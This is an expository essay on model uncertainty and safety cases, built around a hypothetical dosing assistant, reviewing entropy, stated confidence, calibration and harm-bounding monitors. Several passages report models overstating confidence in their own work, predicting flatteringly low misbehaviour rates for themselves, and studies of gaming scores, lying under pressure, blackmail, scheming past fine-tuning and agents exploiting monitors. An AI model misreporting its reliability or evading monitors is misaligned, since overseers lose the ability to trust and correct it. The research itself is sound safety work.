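A model's semantic entropy is fixed by the checkpoint, the decoder, the question and the rule for grouping answers, but ten samples give only an estimate of it. If the assistant answers "250 mg" 90% of the time and "500 mg" the other 10%, its true entropy is 0.33. There is still a 35% chance that all ten samples agree ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$), which would make the estimate zero. Even if the assistant gives another dose a quarter of the time, all ten answers will match on about one such question in 18. The discrete estimate is too low on average because it gives no weight to meanings that don't appear in the sample.

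More samples reduce this error but require more computation to generate and compare the answers. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduce the number needed with a Bayesian estimator. They start with a prior distribution over the possible probabilities of the meanings and update it with each sampled answer, so meanings that haven't appeared yet keep some weight. They also use the token probabilities. If the assistant has written "250 mg twice daily" and the probability of that exact text is 0.55, then the meaning "250 mg twice daily" must have a probability of at least 0.55. They estimate the likely number of meanings from 200 other questions, because nobody knows in advance how many a question allows.

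The result is a distribution over possible values of the entropy. The program can keep sampling until the variance of this distribution is small enough, which gives difficult questions more samples than easy ones. Across three models and four question sets, Ciosek and colleagues' method needed on average 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC. The advantage is largest when there are few samples. For Llama 3.2 on trivia questions, the AUROC with two samples was 0.77, against 0.70 for the discrete version. With five samples, it was 0.79 against 0.78.

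That variance is a form of developer uncertainty about the model's entropy, not its failure rate. With unlimited samples the variance would fall to zero, but a wrong dose that the assistant always repeats would still have an entropy of zero. Pawar and colleagues' results fit this. They tried two corrections for meanings missing from the sample, and with GPT-5.4 neither changed the AUROC by more than 0.03 on any dataset.

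### Using agreement to sort answers

Some clinicians have taken up the method. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes low-entropy answers as more trustworthy and recommends the method as a "safety gate" in clinical workflows. The comparison is reasonable where a model's errors are unstable, since wrong answers then tend to have higher entropy. But a gate also needs a known error rate among the answers it lets through. An AUROC doesn't provide one, because it depends only on how a score orders right and wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.79 is compatible with almost any overall error rate. In Ma and colleagues' tests, if a gate had released only unanimous answers, 14% of them would have been wrong in one setting and 44% in another.

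High entropy doesn't prove an error either. Pawar and colleagues give the example of asking how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, where 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction. The assistant's answers may vary in the same way when a nurse leaves out a child's weight.

The developer of the dosing assistant could still use semantic entropy to decide which answers a pharmacist should check first. The developer could sample ten more answers to each of the 1,200 questions whose answers passed the confidence threshold, and the pharmacist could start with those where the assistant contradicts itself. This might catch some of the 12 wrong answers, but not any that the assistant repeats every time. To find out how many of those there are, the developer would have to grade answers on which all the samples agree.

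## Reading the confidence a model states

A developer can also ask the assistant how sure it is. Stated confidence requires neither token probabilities nor repeated samples, so developers can get it even from commercial models whose internal values they can't see.

### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask for a percentage. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer each multiple-choice question with a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. The percentage is meant to be the chance that the letter is right, but the model generates it by sampling tokens, as it does all its text. If the assistant writes "97%" after a dose, the token "97" has its own probability, perhaps 0.6, and another sample might have contained "90". *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026)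 therefore treats a raw stated score as one noisy observation.

A model can also use a verbal scale, such as low, medium and high, or hedge with words like "probably". Someone then has to turn the words into numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) paid people to rate hedged sentences from 0 to 100 and trained a small model on the ratings. The small model's scores were typically about 7 points off the average rating. These scores measure how sure a sentence sounds to readers, and readers differ. Tao and colleagues accept both 30% and 70% as reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple."

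Hedging can also be a matter of style. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on Classical Chinese texts, with no later training to follow instructions. The model predicted accounts of real historical events better than accounts of invented ones, so it had learned some history. Yet phrases such as "I do not know" appeared more often in its replies to familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than to unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Officials in classical texts often open with such a phrase and then answer in detail. Chen and colleagues call the difference in rates only suggestive, because all the measurements came from one training run.

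Kadavath and colleagues introduced a third method in 2022. The model is shown a question with a proposed answer, which can come from anyone, and is asked whether the answer is true. P(True) is the probability that the model's next token is "True". The related P(IK), for "I know", concerns the question alone, before any answer is proposed.

Timing matters for percentages too, because a model that states its confidence before reasoning can base it only on the question, while one that states it afterwards can also use its reasoning and answer (*CALIBER*, 2026). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* adds that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so a developer has to specify which signal a test covers.

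### How well stated confidence tracks correctness

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions on spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, at 0.105. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Brier scores also reward accuracy, so they don't measure calibration alone.

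The best way to ask for a model's confidence varies by model. On short factual questions, Tao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's percentages separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). When they told it to hedge if unsure, its hedges scored 0.82. GPT-5 was the opposite, scoring 0.72 for percentages and 0.53 for hedges. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, P(True) scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on three sets of questions, while percentages scored between 0.71 and 0.74.

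Several studies have tested newer models or longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked each one to review its own solutions and estimate the chance that each was correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. It settled 9 of the 87 that remained after an audit. Letting the model choose the problems probably made it look more overconfident, because it would tend to list problems whose chances it had overestimated.

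*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests agents that answer questions. *EarthRecord* (2026) uses questions about land change in satellite images. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) has models guess who wrote a text.

| Model | Task | Mean stated confidence | Share right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Programming, after the attempt | 73% | 35% | Kaddour and colleagues |
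| Gemini 3 Pro | Programming, after the attempt | 77% | 22% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming, after the attempt | 61% | 27% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures, before the attempt | 62% | 10% | Khaitan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Question answering by agents | about 98% | about 82% | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* |
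| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming a text's author | 43% | 5% | *Frontier models need only one text* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Naming a text's author | 15% | 17% | *Frontier models need only one text* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Satellite questions that need calculation | 71% | 94% | *EarthRecord* |
| GPT-6 Sol | Satellite questions that need a map | 77% | 80% | *EarthRecord* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Satellite questions that need a map | 91% | 66% | *EarthRecord* |

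Most, but not all, of these errors are overconfidence. *AgentTime* (2026) reports a similar split on programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their own scores by 20 percentage points on average, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own by more than 10. The older models gave their estimates in the same turn as the work and Opus 5 gave its estimates in a separate turn, so the procedure may explain part of the difference. Model size may also matter. *Blind Spots* (2026) collected estimates before command-line tasks began and found that GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 to 15 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

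Models also use the confidence scale differently. In *EarthRecord*, Opus 5.5 stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 1.9% of its runs and was right in all of them. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 89.1% of its runs and was right in 84.9% of those. A rule that released answers only at 0.9 or above would hold back nearly all of Opus 5.5's correct answers and let through most of Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes.

Badly calibrated confidence estimates can still rank answers usefully. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had assigned at least 75% confidence, but only 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, though this is based on only nine successes, some of which shared a method of proof. On the programming tasks, the ranking was hardly informative, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 for reviews of finished work. Estimates made before any attempt had slightly higher AUROCs, 0.53 to 0.64, but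 the differences were within the margin of error.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by about as much on correct solutions as on faulty ones. Fitting a correction curve to solutions already marked correct or faulty worked much better, cutting the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.42 to 0.01. But the curve doesn't make the scores better at separating correct solutions from faulty ones, and with an AUROC of 0.58 they are still little help in deciding which solutions to check.

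### Training for honest confidence

Developers can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a common reward,

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is right on 70% of some group of questions. Its average penalty is 0.21 if it states 0.7 each time and 0.27 if it states 0.95, so the accurate number earns more.

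Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used an algebraically identical reward. Training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of the model's errors that were strongly overconfident fell from 89% to 4%. Their analysis of the model's internal states suggests that the pretrained model already carried a weak signal of its own reliability, which training made it express. A hospital using such a model would see about as many wrong doses as before training, but the model would state far fewer of them with high confidence.

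The improvement is smaller on unfamiliar material. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with this reward, the average gap fell from 34 to 14 points on mathematics, but only from 47 to 31 on general questions. The model's confidence also stayed clustered at a few high values. Accuracy was 39% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only 10% lower.

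Wang and colleagues attribute the bunching to reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen or weaken numbers that the model writes during training. Before this training, the models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. They therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples spread evenly across the confidence scale. This reduced the gaps to 9 points on mathematics and 18 on general questions, though the gap was still twice as large on the unfamiliar material.

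### Predicting behaviour

These measurements mostly concern one answer or one task. A developer who needs a failure rate might also ask the assistant, "How often will you give in when a nurse insists on the wrong dose?" That question is about thousands of conversations that are not in the model's context. It is closer to what the developer wants to know than "How sure are you of this answer?", but there is weaker evidence that models can answer it.

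Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared predictions with behaviour on nine evaluations. These covered exam knowledge, demographic bias, giving in to a user's pushback, gaming a scoring system, lying under pressure, misusing tools, breaking an airline's rules as a booking agent, handing customers over to staff, and harmful acts such as blackmail. They tested six small and medium models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total.

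Each evaluation had several conditions, which for pushback were exam subjects. A model answered 20 questions, a user insisted on a different option, and Blandfort and Pawar recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer. They also asked the model to predict that rate for each subject. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in line and about 0 if they are unrelated. A model that predicted the same rate for every condition scored zero. They chose their prompts using one part of the data, wrote down their main claims, and then scored the rest of the data once.

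When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.04, averaged over models and evaluations. Showing a model its measured rates under other conditions raised this to 0.19, and showing it the exact test questions raised it to 0.24.

The later figures are weak evidence of self-knowledge, because other sources predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as the model itself did. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the same test questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28, a difference from 0.24 that chance could explain. The average of what other models predicted about themselves gave 0.35. A separate model that read the target's measured history predicted the target's behaviour better than the target did, 0.28 against 0.19. The average measured behaviour of the other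 models, which involved no stated predictions, gave 0.53.

Asking about "you" did change the level of the predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject, but it did give in.

These results have several limits. The correlations show whether a model can predict where it will fail more often, but the flattering bias is better evidence of whether it can predict its overall failure rate. Each correlation rests on only 7 to 33 conditions. Models agreed so closely on which exam subjects are hard that the exam tests could hardly have detected self-knowledge, although the airline tests left plenty of room to detect it. In the tests with long interactions, models saw only the opening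 situation. Some frontier models never misbehaved in certain tests, so no correlation could be calculated, and they may have recognised that they were being tested. Frontier models predicted their own behaviour no better than smaller models did, but the margin of error allows for a small advantage. Blandfort and Pawar also could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

Other researchers do find self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews work by Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to predict their own responses and found that they did this better than other models could. It also describes models fine-tuned to have random preferences. Their reports of how heavily they weighed each feature of a choice correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Because the preferences were random, general knowledge could not explain this match, but the models may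 have looked up a fact about their preferences that fine-tuning had stored. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations do, even when those models are stronger.

By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on records of their own and each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can, but it does not conclude that they observe their own processing. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed.

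The studies may disagree partly because the models had to predict different things. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's computation on a single prompt contains information about its response to that prompt, but that no single computation contains a rate over many situations. The study of learned preferences does not fit this explanation as well, because those preferences applied across many choices. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

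The practical advice for the hospital's developer is the same on either view. The developer would have to check the assistant's self-prediction against measured rates, and would no longer need the prediction after measuring them. If the developer can't measure the rates, the measured behaviour of similar models is a better guide than the assistant's account of itself.

### Ranking answers and triggering checks

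A developer can use stated confidence to decide which answers a pharmacist sees first, once it has tested that confidence on the same kind of question. Suppose the dosing assistant states its confidence as a percentage. In the developer's test, 1% of the answers at 0.95 or above were wrong, compared with 36% of the rest (288 of 800). This difference makes 0.95 a useful threshold for a check, and the difference would be just as useful if the assistant had written 0.6 wherever it wrote 0.95.

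Stated confidence can also trigger other checks. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable, and used a small classifier to decide which markers should start a document search. The system started a search for 88% of wrong answers, compared with 15% before training.

A threshold's test results apply only to the setup in which the developer tested it. If the developer rewords the request for a confidence, asks for words instead of percentages or installs a new checkpoint, the 1% and 36% may no longer hold, and someone has to mark a new set of answers. If the assistant is asked how often its released answers will be wrong and replies "under 1%", that reply cannot replace the 1,200 marked answers, even though it is close to the error rate measured from them.

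## Finding where a safety argument confuses the two

The sentence "uncertainty on released answers is low" could describe either the dosing assistant's confidence or its developer's evidence. A safety case may use the sentence in one sense and then draw a conclusion that depends on the other, and even a reader who knows the difference can miss the switch.

### The rewriting test

To find where a safety argument confuses the model's confidence with its developer's uncertainty, a reviewer can rewrite each sentence about uncertainty to specify who is uncertain, about what, and on what evidence. The reviewer then checks whether the next step of the argument still follows.

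The first half of the sentence "Uncertainty on released answers is 1%, so fewer than 2% of them will be wrong" has two possible meanings. It might mean "The assistant gave its released answers a mean confidence of 0.99, computed from its weights and each question." The second half then doesn't follow, because nothing connects the assistant's confidence with correct doses. The first half might instead mean "The developer marked 1,200 released answers and found that 12 were wrong." That is evidence about errors, although the developer still has to allow for chance in the sample and show that future questions will be similar.

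Safety engineers have names for this kind of fault. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists equivocation, the inconsistent use of a key term, among the flaws to check for. In its example, "uplift" has a stricter meaning in the main claims than in the claims that support them. The paper also describes "undercutting defeaters", which are doubts about whether the evidence supports the claim rather than doubts about the evidence itself. The rewriting test finds doubts of this kind. Stating the missing premise and supporting it often resolves them, and an argument that already does this passes the test.

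The table rewrites five sentences that might appear in a safety case for the dosing assistant. All five are invented.

| Sentence in the safety case | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| Average confidence is 99%, so the system is reliable. | The assistant gave its released answers a mean confidence of 0.99, computed from its weights and each question. |
| Entropy is low, so the answer is safe. | The assistant's ten sampled answers to this question had the same meaning. |
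| Epistemic uncertainty is low, so we know how the system behaves here. | The assistant's answer hardly changed when the developer randomly switched off parts of its network. |
| The assistant asks when it is unsure, so harm is limited. | The software sends a question to a pharmacist whenever the assistant's confidence is below 0.95. |
| There is a 20% chance that our tests miss a serious fault. | A language model answered "20%", based on its training data and the prompt. |

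### Average confidence and low entropy

A safety argument that infers a model's reliability from its average confidence needs evidence that the model is calibrated. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) review 217 papers relevant to certification and warn against reading a model's scores as probabilities without such evidence.

An average can also obscure which questions the uncertainty concerns. The assistant's mean confidence could be 0.99 whether its 12 errors were spread across the hospital or all concerned children. A reviewer should ask which questions went into the average and what share of the answers to those questions were marked wrong.

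Low entropy needs similar support, because an assistant can give the same wrong dose every time. A hospital that used semantic entropy as a "safety gate", as the clinical review recommends, would still release that dose. A safety claim also has to account for how dangerous a wrong answer is, which semantic entropy does not measure. If one answer in ten differs from the rest, the entropy is the same whether that answer is slightly too low a dose or a tenfold overdose.

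### "Epistemic uncertainty" and proxies for error

Tambon and colleagues illustrate the difference between a developer's knowledge and a model's uncertainty with the sine function. A conventional program can compute it by shifting the input into a standard range and adding up the series

$$\sin x = x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \dots$$

If the programmer stops after the $x^{15}$ term, the error for any input between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ is at most $\pi^{17}/17!$, which is less than one in a million, apart from rounding. The programmer can prove this without running the program. A neural network can also learn the sine function from examples, but there is usually no such proof for it. Tambon and colleagues list estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as the neural network's counterpart to the error bound, and call them "proxies of model error".

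One paper describes epistemic uncertainty as "our lack of knowledge about the task" that results from limited data. One method it gives for computing this uncertainty, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a network several times with different units switched off at random and measures how much the predictions vary. That variation is a property of the network, although "our" in the definition refers to people. Suppose the developer has never tested the assistant on questions about premature babies, and the assistant recommends the same dose in every dropout run. Its epistemic score would be zero, but the developer would know almost nothing about its error rate on such questions.

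Tambon and colleagues do not confuse a model's confidence with its developer's uncertainty. They point out that uncertainty estimates have no true values to be checked against and that there is no universal way to evaluate them, so developers have to judge the estimates by how well they predict errors. In a driving example they cite, researchers evaluated uncertainty as a proxy for the risk of a crash within the next few seconds. Inferring that a crash is more likely because the network is uncertain is sound if someone has compared the network's uncertainty with actual crashes in similar conditions.

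Even a measured error rate needs a clear denominator. Tambon and colleagues describe the remaining error rate, which is the number of confident wrong answers divided by the number of all answers in the test. For the dosing assistant, this is 12 out of 2,000, or 0.6%. But the hospital's limit applies only to released answers, and 12 of those 1,200, or 1%, were wrong. A safety case that compared 0.6% with the limit would understate the relevant error rate by two fifths.

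The label "epistemic" can bring in further assumptions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* criticises an influential 2017 paper on computer vision by Kendall and Gal for wrongly associating a model's own uncertainty with its accuracy, and for the misleading statement that epistemic uncertainty increases on inputs unlike the training data. A reviewer who finds this assumption in a safety case should ask for test results on such inputs. The reviewer should also ask who wrote the answer key, because the key itself may be wrong. For example, if the pharmacists share a mistaken belief about a dose, marking the assistant against their answers will not reveal the mistake.

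### Asking when unsure

A model that asks for help when unsure can prevent many errors. In the developer's test, the 0.95 threshold would have sent 288 of the assistant's 300 wrong answers to a pharmacist, along with 512 correct ones.

The software is certain to follow this rule, but that doesn't limit how many confident answers are wrong. If a new checkpoint made 24 confident errors instead of 12, the software would still follow the rule, and the wards would receive twice as many wrong doses.

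The argument also depends on how reliably the pharmacist catches wrong answers. If the pharmacist missed one in 20 of the wrong answers, about 14 would get through, which is more than the assistant released on its own. The safety case therefore needs the pharmacist's error rate under the expected workload.

Tambon and colleagues discuss this design in transport systems, where a model that doesn't recognise an input can hand control to a backup. They say certification would need guarantees about how often a detector misses an unfamiliar input and lets an unsafe prediction through. In 2021 they wrote that researchers had not yet developed such guarantees. They add that a detector's measured performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the testers choose.

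Tambon and colleagues' review includes a 2020 proposal to certify only the monitor, the part of the system that detects the network's faults and recovers from them. They note that this makes certification easier only if the monitor is simpler to certify than the network. A simple monitor might compare a dose with a fixed maximum for the patient's weight, and an engineer could check that rule directly. If the monitor is the assistant's own confidence, the developer has to show that the confidence is low when the assistant is wrong, which is nearly as hard as certifying the network.

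### A model's probability as the developer's own

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, to an argument that an AI system can't cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The method needs probabilities for claims that no test can settle, such as the claim that a company would shut down a dangerous system. Organisations often get such estimates from the Delphi method, in which experts give forecasts, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own.

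Barrett and colleagues used language models in place of the experts. They ran 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and regulatory policy analyst. They set the temperature to 1.5 to encourage varied answers. The panel answered in up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted toward instances whose answers changed less between rounds.

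The team then used the panel to estimate the probability of eight defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case. It gave 71% to cyber risks outpacing monitoring, 68% to overall test scores missing real capabilities, and 19% to models scheming to bypass fine-tuning. Barrett and colleagues describe the results as a numerical estimate of "how confident we are in each defeater being sustained". Under the rewriting test, the 68% estimate becomes "GPT-4o-mini, prompted in 40 roles, gave 68%, based on training data up to October 2023 and a description of the problem." The developer needs a reason to trust the panel on this kind of question before it can be 68% confident too.

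Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. All the questions had appeared after 1 December 2023, so the model's training data should not have contained the answers. The panel's forecasts were better calibrated than those of the Metaculus community, even though the human forecasters could sometimes use more than six months of later news. This is fairly good evidence that the method gives sensible probabilities for questions like these.

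The calibration score is weaker evidence that the panel can tell which events will happen. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the community's, and cautious forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. A calibration score alone is therefore not enough to support the paper's conclusion that language models can predict certain events "as well as or better than humans".

The test questions also differed from the defeaters. A Metaculus question has a date and a rule for deciding the answer. The defeater "Aggregated scores miss real capabilities" has neither, and it could be true of one system and false of another. Without an agreed way to settle such statements, nobody can check whether about 68% of those given a 68% probability are true.

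The reported margins can also mislead. Barrett and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times for each defeater and found standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points, which they present as a sign of consistency. These margins measure how much the results vary between runs, so they can't reveal an error that every run shares. Because all 50 "experts" have the same weights and training data, their agreement is much like agreement among sampled answers. In the Metaculus test, the panel's estimates did tend to vary more on questions it got wrong, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

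Barrett and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sun, where past records show that such forecasts are right 19 times in 20. They explain that the resulting 95% confidence is a property of the forecasting process, separate from the forecast itself. Likewise, a developer can reasonably adopt a model's probability given a record of the model's performance on similar questions. A record on Metaculus questions is a start, but the developer would need one on past safety cases whose doubts have since been settled.

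Barrett and colleagues chose language models because they lacked the time and access to consult human experts, and for now they expect human experts to take part, alone or with help from models. They agree with the designers of Assurance 2.0 that the method's probabilities are more useful for comparisons than as trusted absolute values. Even comparisons are difficult here, because seven of the eight estimates lie between 62% and 73%, and most of the differences between them are no larger than the margins.

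A panel of people and models, which Barrett and colleagues favour, could mix up their uncertainties in another way. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked people and ten language models to read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and estimate the probability from Sonia's point of view. Seven of the models gave numbers similar to people's, but when a statement was commonly known to be true or false, this affected the models' numbers much more than people's. Newer models may do better. A developer who uses a model to turn a pharmacist's written opinion into a percentage should still check that the result reflects the pharmacist's view and not the model's.

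### A cautious predictor that bounds harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's uncertainty in a way that avoids these faults. It proposes a separate predictor that checks each action an AI system is about to take and blocks it if the probability of harm might be too high. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, the true probability of harm is unlikely ever to exceed the predictor's estimate.

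The paper explains the idea with a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the majority can outvote the one who correctly predicts harm. If it goes by the most pessimistic member, it can't underestimate the harm. The predictor can ignore theories that the data have made very implausible.

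The predictor starts with a prior probability for each theory and uses Bayes' rule to update it as data arrive. The updated probability is the theory's posterior. The predictor then ranks the theories by posterior and keeps every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Call the set of theories it keeps $S_\alpha$. For a proposed action in context $x$, after data $D$, the bound is

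$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^{*}, D) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in S_\alpha} \Pr(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D),$$

where $\tau^{*}$ is the true theory. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at all times and for all actions with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$.

The proof uses the fact that, if the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior does not increase on average. The chance that a positive quantity with this property ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. Since $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times that prior, the true theory stays in the set, and the most pessimistic theory in the set predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

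Suppose a predictor for the hospital has four theories of how a child's body processes a drug, each with a prior of 0.25. After some data, it evaluates a proposed dose:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 1.3%, so a rule that allowed up to 2% would permit the dose. For a 95% guarantee, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\alpha$ must be below 0.0125. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, all four theories stay in the set, the bound is 50%, and the predictor blocks the dose. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.03 removes theory D and lowers the bound to 1%, but the guarantee then holds with less than 88% probability.

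Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent observations from one fixed distribution. The predictor picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm, which is theory D in this example, and uses that theory's probability of harm. The bound applies once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much, so a developer can't tell from the theorem alone whether they have enough.

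They tested both versions in a simulated game with ten slot-machine levers. A lever's average payout depended on its known features and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values, which gave 1,024 possible theories. If a payout was too high, the machine exploded and the game ended. With a very small $\alpha$, the predictor blocked nearly every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a large $\alpha$, it blocked few actions, the machine often exploded, and the predictor usually underestimated the danger of levers with a 50% chance of exploding. With an intermediate $\alpha$, it performed about as well as the simpler rule of averaging over theories. A 95% guarantee with equal priors would require an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, which is small enough that one would expect the predictor to be extremely cautious.

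The game met two conditions that a developer would have to establish in practice. The first is that the true theory is among those the predictor considers. Posteriors add up to 1 even if every theory is wrong, so they can't show that the right one is missing. Bengio and colleagues note that in that case, with independent data, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth. These theories best predict the observations overall, but they could still be badly wrong about a rare overdose. The hospital would need pharmacologists to argue that the list of theories is adequate. It would also need to justify $\alpha$, since the limit on $\alpha$ depends on the true theory's prior. If the list is finite, the developer can use the smallest prior on the list in place of the true theory's prior.

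The second condition is that the records of harm are accurate. One theory might predict when a child is harmed, and another when a nurse files a report of harm. As long as every harm leads to a report, the two theories fit the data equally well, however much data there is. After the first unreported harm, the data start to favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories in the set until a harm goes unreported, so the predictor could block an action that would interfere with the records. This works only if such interference is harmful according to the correct theory. The hospital would also have to audit its own reporting, because the predictor has no data on unreported harms.

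Real systems would add a third difficulty, because nobody can compute exact posteriors over theories detailed enough to describe a hospital. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate these posteriors, and list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem. They are particularly concerned that the system proposing actions might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate. They also list excessive caution and the problem of turning a written description of harm into something a model can estimate.

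With these premises stated, the argument passes the rewriting test. The predictor's uncertainty is about which of the listed theories is true, given the recorded data, and the bound on harm follows by proof. The developer's remaining uncertainty is about whether the premises hold. The dosing assistant's confidence of 0.97 can't replace the predictor's probabilities in this argument, because it isn't a posterior over explicit theories of how children respond to a drug, and no theorem connects it to a limit on harm.

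## Listing what the model's confidence cannot reveal

The dosing assistant's weights and context contain nothing about next year's mix of patients, so that mix can't affect its confidence. A hidden fault may be in the weights, but it need not affect the assistant's confidence on questions that don't trigger it. A safety case therefore needs a list of what the developer doesn't know, and the developer can't get that list from the model's output.

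### Which unknowns can have a probability

Some items on such a list can be assigned a probability, while others allow only a reasoned judgement. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adopts four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow to tell them apart.

| Level | What is uncertain | How to express it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the system or its surroundings | A variance |
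| 2 | How far a measurement may be from the true value | A confidence interval |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | A subjective probability, with reasons |
| 4 | How the system and its surroundings work | A ranking or a reasoned judgement |

For the dosing assistant, level 1 covers the random variation in its sampled answers, and level 2 covers the statistical error in a count of 12 wrong answers out of 1,200. Level 3 covers whether those 1,200 answers resemble next year's. Level 4 includes kinds of question or harm that nobody at the hospital has thought of. Burton and Herd's examples come from driving, so deciding where a hospital's unknowns belong takes some judgement.

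Burton and Herd also grade the severity of the uncertainty at each level. It is mild if there is enough information for a precise judgement and severe if there is only enough for a partial one. If there is too little for any judgement, they call it ignorance. In their view, a safety argument deserves high confidence only if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels. They add that ignorance at level 4 can't be resolved from within the system, only by someone with other knowledge of the system and its environment.

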